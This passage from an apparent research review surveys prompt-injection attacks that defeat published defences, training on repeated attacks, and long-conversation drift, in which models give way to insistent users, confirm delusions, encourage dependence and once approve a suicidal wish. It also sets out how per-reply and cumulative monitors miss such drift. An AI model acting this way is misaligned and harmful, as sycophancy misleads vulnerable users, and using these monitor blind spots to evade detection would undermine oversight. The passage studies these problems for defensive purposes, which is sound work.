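As Willison noted, the reported attack success rates for most of the 12 defences were originally near zero. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the reported rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case the team tested. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret word. Its developers had reported that it missed almost nothing, but the attackers got past it every time. Attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different tasks, so they warn against ranking them by these figures.

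More than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes together beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The classifiers' false alarms also look worse here than in the tests by He and colleagues. PIGuard nearly halved the number of tasks that Gemini completed here, but in their tests it did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance when there was no attack. The agents differed, and the two teams may have set the classifier up differently, so an operator would have to measure the loss on its own traffic. Protect AI's detector also misclassified some of the secrets that the attackers were trying to steal as attacks, and removed them.

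Some defences still helped. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, although the researchers expected a larger search budget to overcome it. They also consider detectors useful against careless attackers. They left out CaMeL and similar designs because in most of the scenarios the agent would settle its plan before reading the attacker's text, so the search was bound to fail. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

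The search could also see how the agent responded and, for the classifiers, the confidence score, which a stranger sending emails could not. But someone who wanted to attack the travel company's customers could open an account there, email himself and watch what the assistant did. This practice would leave a run of flagged emails in his account, so its history may expose him even though the victim's history reveals nothing.

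### Training on the same attack many times

Developers often train a model on injections that have already worked against it. Tests published by He and colleagues in November 2026 cast doubt on whether more of these examples make the model safer. The researchers used two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested them against three new kinds of attack on 40 other tasks.

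They repeated this with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each model in two ways. In *imitation*, the model learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. In *reinforcement learning*, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked by the most successful of the three new attacks. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attack tool.

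| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack examples from Qwen | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked: Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Hijacked: Qwen, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attack examples from Llama | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked: Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Hijacked: Llama, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, but only the first gap is large. The others are one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Because both models were trained, the comparison does not show that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no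 training.

He and colleagues think the tools had found a few tricks and reused them. A tool is rewarded whenever an attack works, so once it finds a successful one, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, its training does little to push it towards others. Both tools had safeguards against repetition, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the resulting attacks may see thousands of examples but learn to resist only a handful of techniques.

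To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. They measured how well the list explained attacks that the tools had not produced. For both tools, the score levelled off early or drifted down, even though the collections of attacks kept growing.

PIPETTE's attack tool receives an extra reward of *s*(1 − *E*), where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the techniques already on the list explain the attack. Rewording a listed technique therefore brings almost no extra reward. This tool produced the largest collection for each model and the models that were hardest to hijack, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. The researchers do not claim that repetition explains the whole difference, and they have not checked the language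 model's scores against human judgement.

*AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment that comes closer to showing that repetitive examples can do harm. After developers added attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's training, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. The paper also describes a case in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A model could therefore do well on a test with poisoned emails and still fail if a user pasted the same text into the chat.

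After the full PIPETTE training, attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. That result is promising, but the attackers were weak. In one of the two search methods, which He and colleagues borrowed from Nasr and colleagues, a small model wrote the attacks instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the earlier team had used. This version succeeded against an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B only 17.5% of the time, while the original beat the larger Llama-3.3-70B in every scenario.

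### What the laboratories report

Developers' own figures have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. If that benchmark is the Gray Swan test, Mythos 5.1's rate should be below 2.0%.

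These numbers are far better than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they come from different tests with fewer attempts. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and typical of real use (dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough 95% upper limit). The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved.

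Comparisons between companies need particular care. Gray Swan also tests models with an automated attacker called Shade, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. The company collected 85 recordings of agents at work. It replays each one to a point where an outsider could have planted text, inserts an attack, and checks whether the model being tested carries out the attacker's task in its next turn. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work better on Claude than on other models, and this could make the other models look safer than they are.

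## How long ordinary conversations change a model's behaviour

The gate transcript is an example of a *benign persistent conversation*. The change in the assistant's replies to the widow looks like *drift*, in which a model's behaviour gradually moves away from how it would answer the same request in a fresh conversation.

A conversation is "benign" if the user is not trying to make the model break its rules, though it can still end badly for the user. "Persistent" can mean that the conversation is long or that the user is insistent. A programmer might work with an assistant for 300 turns without pressing any point twice, while a traveller might tell it four times in five minutes that it has her baggage allowance wrong. The traveller's conversation is benign if she thinks she is right. If she suspects that a rule forbids the answer she wants and keeps pushing to get past it, she is attempting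 a jailbreak. The widow's conversation was both long and insistent, because she kept returning to the gates.

### Drift, memory and mistakes

A model's answers should change as a conversation reveals more about the user. If a user has mentioned by turn 200 that her husband died, the assistant should probably answer her more gently than it would answer a stranger. Comparing its replies with those of a model that lacks this information would count the added gentleness as drift.

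A fairer comparison would give the fresh model a short note of the relevant facts, followed by her latest message. If that model does not read meaning into the gates, something other than the facts has changed the assistant's behaviour. The note must describe the airline staff's signals as something she believes, because stating them as fact could lead the fresh model into the same error.

Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes a similar process, in which a model's replies come to depend less on the current message and more on the conversation history. The paper offers no data, but it usefully explains why this change may be hard to detect. The user may find the model increasingly familiar and helpful as it happens, so she has little reason to complain.

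Drift also differs from a loss of accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving the instructions either all at once or piece by piece over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread over several turns. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. The travel assistant makes a plain mistake if it miscounts a customer's bags after a long conversation, but it goes off-policy when it agrees with the widow about the gates.

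### Early replies that stay in the context

A model may make mistakes late in a conversation because of an early assumption. In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, simulated users left out part of what they wanted at first, so the models had to guess. A model that guessed wrong tended to build on its guess and did not recover when the user gave more information.

The model's own replies add to the problem because they stay in the context. When the assistant called the gate changes "striking" at turn 120, that remark became part of the input for the next 80 turns. Such replies have no authority, but they can influence a model even if it doesn't treat them as instructions.

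Laban and Hayashi used tasks that a program could mark, and their results date from May 2025, so they are only indirect evidence about a conversation with a grieving customer. In jailbreak experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, changing the earlier exchanges changed the answer to the same final request. This is more direct evidence that conversation history affects a model's behaviour, although the simulated users were attackers.

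### The fading system prompt

A model uses *attention* to determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. As a conversation grows, the system prompt makes up less of the context and may receive less attention. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to a 2024 study by Li, Liu and colleagues, who found that models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. That study used Llama 2, now an old model.

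Leins and colleagues found a similar decline in newer models. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two downloadable models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Some of the models playing the student received reminders during the conversation.

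| Reminder given to the model playing the student | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling it to remember its character, at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The whole character description again, at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| A new instruction about the behaviour that had faded, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

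Each reminder applied only to the student's next reply. Ratings at the fixed points stayed roughly level over stretches that followed a reminder and fell by about five points over the others. That would be expected if the original instruction were losing its influence. But the judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has already described a bad morning may have less to say about it later. The stretches without reminders also included the steep early decline, which came before any student had received a reminder.

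A small pilot by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, gives some evidence that a safety instruction's influence does not fade quickly during a conversation. They ran 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users. Periodic prompts to keep the model grounded lowered its endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, and a safety instruction given only once did about as well. The repeated prompts should have done better if the single instruction's influence had faded quickly, though a test with nine users could easily miss a modest difference.

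If the system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows longer, the travel assistant could stop following the company's rule on fares. This is a less convincing explanation for the gate transcript, because the rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs comes from OpenAI, and the model should have learned it in training.

### Giving way to repeated disagreement

Sycophancy is a more obvious explanation for the assistant's change of mind about the gates. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested how a model responds to persistent disagreement. One copy of Qwen3-235B defended a position, and a second copy argued against it for ten rounds. The defender's instructions allowed it to keep its position or reconsider. After each round, a different model judged whether the defender had switched sides.

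The odds that it had done so rose by about 65% with each round (the regression coefficient was 0.50, and e^0.50 ≈ 1.65). Telling the defender about the challenger's age, education and personality made no significant difference. But when the challenger argued from invented personal experience, the odds were about 2.4 times as high as with general arguments.

The researchers found the same pattern when the challenger was a user who wanted something now, such as skipping the slow part of a training plan, that would hurt a long-term goal. The defender was supposed to protect the goal, but its odds of giving in rose with each round, and appeals to personal experience made those odds about 4.6 times as high.

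The extra effect of personal experience looks more like deference than persuasion, because personal experience is poor evidence about whether biofuels are sustainable, and the challenger's messages were about the same length in every version. The widow's case for the gates also rested entirely on her own experience. A defender may still change its position because it was given a good argument, and many of the debate topics, including biofuels, have no agreed answer.

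Knowing more about a user can make a model less agreeable. In single replies to people asking for personal advice, eight of nine models were less likely to accept the user's view of the problem when they had a description of the user. Kelley and Riedl think the effect depends on the model's role, because an adviser has reason to challenge someone, while a companion has reason to avoid conflict. The travel assistant began by advising on a delayed suitcase and became a companion.

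Pressing a model also seems to work better when each message adds something new. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found that repeating a harmful request with small changes in wording barely raised the success rate. Kelley and Riedl's challenger, by contrast, wrote a new rebuttal each time.

### Moving away from the trained character

A language model can imitate many kinds of speaker, but developers train it to speak as a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, investigated whether models slip out of this character, or *persona*, during ordinary conversations. Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, calls this "organic persona drift" to distinguish it from the effects of a deliberate attack.

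The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three downloadable models. Each model answered 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the default assistant. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the *Assistant Axis*. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

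The researchers then had other language models hold conversations with the three models about coding, writing, emotional problems suited to therapy, and the nature of AI. For each subject, they created five fictional users with different backgrounds and gave each one 20 topics, for a total of 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 playing the users, in case one of them behaved unusually. The models under test had no system prompt, so the results cannot be explained by a system prompt losing its influence. People checked that all the transcripts read naturally.

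The models moved well away from the assistant persona in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but moved only slightly and stayed within their usual range in the coding and writing conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. Length alone cannot be the cause, since a 15-turn conversation about code left the model roughly where it began.

To find out what moved the models, the researchers analysed about 15,000 user messages for each one. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these numbers to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

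These figures suggest that the user's latest message largely sets the model's position relative to its persona, rather than pushing it a little further away each time. Suppose aₜ is the position of reply *t* and mₜ is the user's message before it. If the pushes accumulated, then aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + f(mₜ), and the message would predict the movement between replies well and the position badly. Lu and colleagues found that the message predicts the position well and the movement badly, which fits aₜ = g(mₜ) better. Under that rule, the movement depends on the previous message as well as the latest one.

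If the model's position depended only on the latest message, it would take the same position in a fresh conversation that began with that message. There would then be no drift in the sense used here, since the model's position would have changed over the evening only because the user's messages did.

The results do not fully support that conclusion. Lu and colleagues point out that each user message depends on the conversation before it, including the model's replies. In one of the messages that moved a model away from its persona, the user accused it of "still hedging", which would make no sense as an opening line. The subject of the conversation may also explain part of the high R². Replies about emotional problems were further from the assistant persona on average, and a message about grief is easy to recognise as part of such a conversation. Sending messages from late in a conversation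 to a fresh copy of the model, with a neutral summary of the facts, would be a better test.

The models tended to drift from the assistant persona when users disclosed emotional pain, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, asked what being a model feels like, or wanted writing in a particular personal voice. They stayed close to it when users asked technical questions or wanted editing, practical advice or help with tasks that had clear limits.

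A model can also return to its usual behaviour. In one test, the researchers instructed Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it answered unethical questions in that role. After a series of requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to its usual range on the axis and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Leaving the assistant persona does not always lead to harm. The researchers put Qwen into different roles and then asked it harmful questions. Its distance from the assistant persona after the first reply correlated moderately with how often it complied (between 0.39 and 0.52). Qwen almost never complied when it was close to the assistant persona. Further away, compliance also depended on the role. Qwen complied more often as a demon than as an angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

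Some of the researchers' longer examples resemble the gate transcript. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen was cautious at first, but when the user later mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama became a lonely user's companion and then approved of the user's wish to leave the world behind, without recognising it as suicidal. When the researchers replayed the conversations while holding the models' activations within their usual range, the harmful replies stopped, which suggests that leaving the persona helped cause them.

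In these examples, a person or a strong model played the user and imitated behaviour likely to cause trouble, so the examples do not show how often such conversations go wrong. The three models were also well behind the leading ones, and the researchers tested all three without step-by-step reasoning.

### When no human is present

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found that when two copies of a model talk to each other, the conversation tends to end up in characteristic states. They call these *attractors*, a term from physics and mathematics for states that a system settles into from many starting points. If models only followed their users, these conversations should not tend toward any particular state.

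Researchers had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning and removed the effect of the topic. Debates between copies began in much the same region of this 384-dimensional space, but each model's replies then moved towards a different region. This also happened when the copies had no side to argue, and in a few settings that the researchers repeated three times.

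Their main measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's replies. They take a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But this distance includes the spread within each set of replies, so two models that ended in exactly the same region would score about 2. Four of the eight models score below 2, though Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 4.1, is clearly separate.

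In debates between different models, each model's behaviour moved towards the other's, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little, while its partners became more like it, for example by commenting on the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4. In at least 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, the copies moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and finally to symbols with few words. One explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than its partner's, and these small increases compounded.

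The same thing could happen between a model and a person if each keeps matching and slightly raising the other's warmth or conviction. But a person brings in news from outside the conversation, and can get bored or stop to sleep. Most of the attractors concern style. For example, a model can comment at length on its own debates without breaking any rule.

### Reassurance and dependence

Two further studies looked directly for replies that could harm a vulnerable user. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, wrote profiles of 50 imaginary patients and had GPT-5.2 play them in conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 also checked the replies for breaches such as promising that nothing bad would happen, taking on the role of a therapist, encouraging the patient to depend on the model, or confirming a harmful belief. Each conversation stopped at the first breach.

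In the first version, the patient followed a plan that began with everyday worries and gradually became more demanding. In the second, the patient adapted to each reply and pressed the model wherever it seemed to be giving in.

| Model | Conversations with a breach, planned version | Average turn of first breach, planned version | Average turn of first breach, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
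| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Average | 87% | 9.2 | 4.6 |

Adaptive patients got a breach in 88% of conversations, so pressing on weak points made breaches come sooner without making them noticeably more common. About half of all breaches were promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious patient that everything would definitely be fine. When adaptive patients had paranoid or delusional beliefs, every breach confirmed such a belief.

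A late first breach does not prove that the model drifted. A model with a constant 10% chance of a breach on every reply would breach at least once in 88% of 20-turn conversations, with the first breach at about turn 7 on average. First breaches in the planned version came somewhat later, so the risk probably rose during the conversation. But the patients' messages also became more demanding, and the study had no comparison group whose messages stayed the same.

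These conversations were also not clearly benign. Cheng and colleagues call the simulated patient an "adversary", and each profile includes a plan for getting the model to break a particular rule. A real patient with panic disorder might ask for the same promise repeatedly without wanting the model to break a rule. The results may still apply to such a patient, because the model would see much the same messages, but they probably overstate how quickly an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

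*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) included the missing control conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, one of them a recently widowed man looking for something to do, in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. In some conversations, the user treated the model as a person, became attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In the control conversations, the same users did none of these. Two other models scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour).

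When users did all three, the first judge found that six of the eight models encouraged them significantly more than in the control conversations. The two exceptions were Claude models. The second judge found an increase in only four models. The judges agreed closely on the ranking of the models but not on the size of the differences, because the second rarely gave a score of 0. The same version of Claude served as the first judge and played the users, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

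As the simulated user kept escalating, scores rose from turn to turn for Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models, stayed almost flat for GPT-5, and were flat or fell slightly for the Claude models. Larger and smaller models from the same company behaved alike, so Singh and colleagues think training matters more than size. They told the simulated user to continue even when the model resisted, which again makes these conversations harsher than most real ones.

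### How a false belief can grow without drift

The widow may have become more certain about the gates even if the assistant's habits never changed. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in a mathematical simulation, with no people or real chatbots. The simulated user is an ideal *Bayesian*, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

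The user begins undecided between a true statement and a false one. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing between the two with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if that means making something up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

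Each report favours one side by 3 to 2, so it multiplies the odds of that side by 1.5. If reports for the false statement outnumber those against it by 12, she will be more than 99% sure of it, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and 99% confidence corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. If she moves towards the false statement early on, she voices it more often, and the chatbot then supplies more evidence for it.

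The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π). Users almost never became 99% sure of the false statement when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it was always sycophantic. Even π = 0.1 raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less damage than one that made it up to agree with the user, so the agreement was part of the problem.

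Making the chatbot truthful reduced the danger but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. The travel assistant could encourage the widow by listing her gate changes and leaving out the flights that left from the gate on her ticket.

Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still became certain of something false more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled the warned user more often than one that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to notice.

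π stays the same throughout each simulated conversation, so a monitoring team that looked only for a change in the chatbot's habits would find none. The chatbot's replies still become one-sided because the user's opinions do. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the latest message predicted a model's position.

### Evidence from real conversations

Almost all of these experiments used a language model to play the user, and that model may drift too. In the study by Leins and colleagues, models lost much of an assigned character within 14 replies. The simulated patients and lonely users in the other experiments might also have drifted, becoming more agreeable or more dramatic than a person would. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by using three models as users and having people read the transcripts, but they too call for a study with human users.

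The evidence from real users is mostly individual cases. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. He later suspected the chatbot of flattering him but went on believing it. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

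Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, warn against treating "AI psychosis" as a new illness. The label covers people whose existing condition got worse as well as people who had never been ill, and psychiatrists already know the kinds of delusion involved. They found only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries, and no systematic research with patients. The reported cases show that long conversations can go badly wrong, but not how often this happens or how much of the harm the chatbot caused.

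In August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, prompted by reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, so ChatGPT might produce harmful content it would normally block. This acknowledgement is important evidence because OpenAI can see far more conversations than any outside researcher and was speaking against its own interests, though it does not identify a cause.

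OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. On tests of emotional dependence, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%. In May 2026, the company announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* to help ChatGPT detect risks that emerge only gradually.

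## Detecting change in ordinary conversations

The gate transcript contains nothing that attack detectors are designed to find. The widow sent no hostile message, no email or web page introduced planted text, and her account looks like that of a loyal customer who enjoys a chat. The fault is in the assistant's replies, so a monitor that read only her messages would miss it. Her message at turn 200 would be the same whether the assistant agreed with her about the gates or gently doubted her.

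A classifier trained to recognise replies that confirm delusions might flag the assistant's answer at turn 200, but the earlier replies are harder to detect. At turn 120 the assistant called the gate changes "striking", which nobody would object to in a conversation about airports. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines this problem formally. A score g(tᵢ), calculated from exchange *i* alone, stays below its alarm threshold throughout, although the conversation as a whole breaks a rule. A second score, G, which also takes the earlier exchanges into account, passes its threshold. The paper is mainly about users who collect a forbidden answer in harmless pieces, but the definition doesn't depend on what the user wants, so it fits the widow's conversation too.

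### Scoring the assistant's replies

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that software cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because harm depends on the user's circumstances and may develop over many conversations. They instead detect eight kinds of reply that might contribute to such harm. In four, the model claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as better than human company, promises unconditional agreement, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

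A simple classifier screens every reply, and a language model checks the ones it selects. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the system's flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. It flagged 1.5% of replies in a general sample of chats and 14.9% in 705 conversations from a study of delusions. The 1.5% is hard to explain, because the combined system is supposed to flag only replies that the language model confirms, yet the language model flagged only 0.4% of the general sample when it checked every reply.

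In the delusion study, after a reply was flagged for a behaviour, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to show the same behaviour, depending on the behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues take this as support for tracking flags over a conversation. However, the same pattern would appear if some conversations were prone to these behaviours from start to finish, so it does not show that the risk builds up.

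The gate transcript might also pass this test. The assistant never promised the widow unconditional agreement, and agreeing with a false belief is not one of the eight behaviours. A team could add it as a ninth, but one exchange may not give enough information to identify it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored each exchange separately and found that the average closely followed the score for the whole conversation. That is encouraging, but the method cannot show how earlier turns change the meaning of a remark such as "striking".

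### Adding up weak evidence

A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, raises an alarm when many slightly high scores follow one another. Page introduced the method in 1954, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. Starting from S₀ = 0, the sum after turn *t* is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k),

where x_t is the score of the latest reply and *k* is an allowance for the scores that ordinary replies receive.

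Suppose every reply in a conversation scores 0.2, *k* is 0.1, and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 1. Each turn adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the alarm sounds at turn 10. An alarm that required a single reply to score 0.5 would never sound.

| Conversation | Scores | Single-reply threshold of 0.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 every turn | No alarm | No alarm; the sum stays at 0 |
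| One bad reply | 0.6 once, then 0.05 | Alarm at once | No alarm; the sum rises to 0.5 and is back at 0 ten turns later |
| Slow slide into a false belief | 0.2 every turn | No alarm | Alarm at turn 10 |
| Harmless but emotional | 0.2 every turn | No alarm | Alarm at turn 10 |

The second row is a reason to run both detectors. The "max" in the formula keeps the sum from falling below zero, which matters in long conversations. If the widow's first 100 replies scored 0.05 and the later ones 0.2, a sum without the max would fall to −5 by turn 100 and take another 60 turns to reach 1, instead of 10.

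The last row shows a more serious problem. Someone who has just arranged a funeral might talk to the assistant for ten turns and get warm replies. If warmth is enough to raise the score to 0.2, the alarm sounds at the same turn as in the dangerous conversation. Adjusting *k* does not help, because the scores themselves do not distinguish the two conversations. With *k* at 0.15, both alarms move to turn 20, and at 0.2 neither sounds.

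*Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined replies that validated a user's emotions. With open-source models, 73–81% of these replies in delusional conversations also confirmed the delusion or helped with something harmful, compared with 28–38% in matched conversations where the user was only distressed. A monitor that scored only emotional validation would miss this difference, so it also needs to score whether a reply accepts something false.

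Long conversations also produce more false alarms. If harmless replies scored exactly *k* on average, random variation would eventually push the sum past any threshold. For a conversation of 200 turns, *k* therefore has to be well above the average score of harmless replies, which makes the detector slower to detect a real change.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a cumulative sum to detect multi-turn jailbreaks, with *k* set at the average for harmless conversations. The system, which also simulates possible next turns, raised an alarm about one turn before the model complied. It wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8% of harmless conversations. Since dangerous conversations are rare, nearly all the alarms from such a detector would be false in ordinary use. The attacks were also short, averaging about nine turns in one of the three test sets.

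Conversation length can make a detector look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues point to a public test set in which every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so counting messages separates the two perfectly. A fair test for drift would need harmless conversations that are as long and as emotional as the harmful ones.

### Changes that begin before the baseline

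To choose *k* for a particular conversation, a detector needs some turns in which the model is behaving normally, but *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found that there may be none. It tested three fairly small or old models in 100-turn conversations in which the user reported events, such as warehouse deliveries, and asked a question about them at every turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions became no harder. A detector that used the first 20 or 30 turns as its baseline would have learned from a model that was already failing.

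GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, but other automatic measures of quality still looked reassuring. The similarity between its repeated attempts at the same answer rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The logical coherence of its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, since a model can reason quite consistently from a wrong stock count.

One conversation also contains too little data to reveal a modest change. Şenol derived the smallest drop in accuracy, δ, that a simple average of *n* answers can detect four times out of five with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

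δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √n.

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's result before and after the change. If accuracy starts at 80%, averaging 20 answers can reveal a drop of about 24 percentage points. Detectors that check at every turn have more chances to raise a false alarm, so they need a larger drop. In simulations, the smallest detectable drop was about 50 points with one conversation, 20 points with six pooled conversations, and 10 points with 18.

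A developer with many conversations could pool them to discover whether a new version of a model does worse at turn 100 than the previous one. Pooling would not help the travel company find the widow, because hers is only one conversation in the pool. Şenol's questions also had exact answers, and it isn't clear how noisy a score for encouraging delusions would be by comparison.

A monitor can partly avoid the baseline problem by measuring how bad a conversation is, as well as whether it is getting worse. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) compares the emotional direction of a chatbot's replies with a profile learned from harmful and safe dialogues. It also measures the level of risk, so it can flag a conversation that has been bad from the start.

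### Asking the same question in a fresh conversation

A team can also test for drift directly. It copies the conversation at some point, asks the same question in the copy and in a fresh conversation, and compares the answers. It then deletes the copy, so the test does not affect the user's conversation.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted copies of 57 real work sessions with unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. Most of the sessions involved programming, and the longest had 2,484 user messages. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and structure, so length alone could not explain a difference in the answers. In one example, the model chose Python after a long session but disclaimed any preference after the filler.

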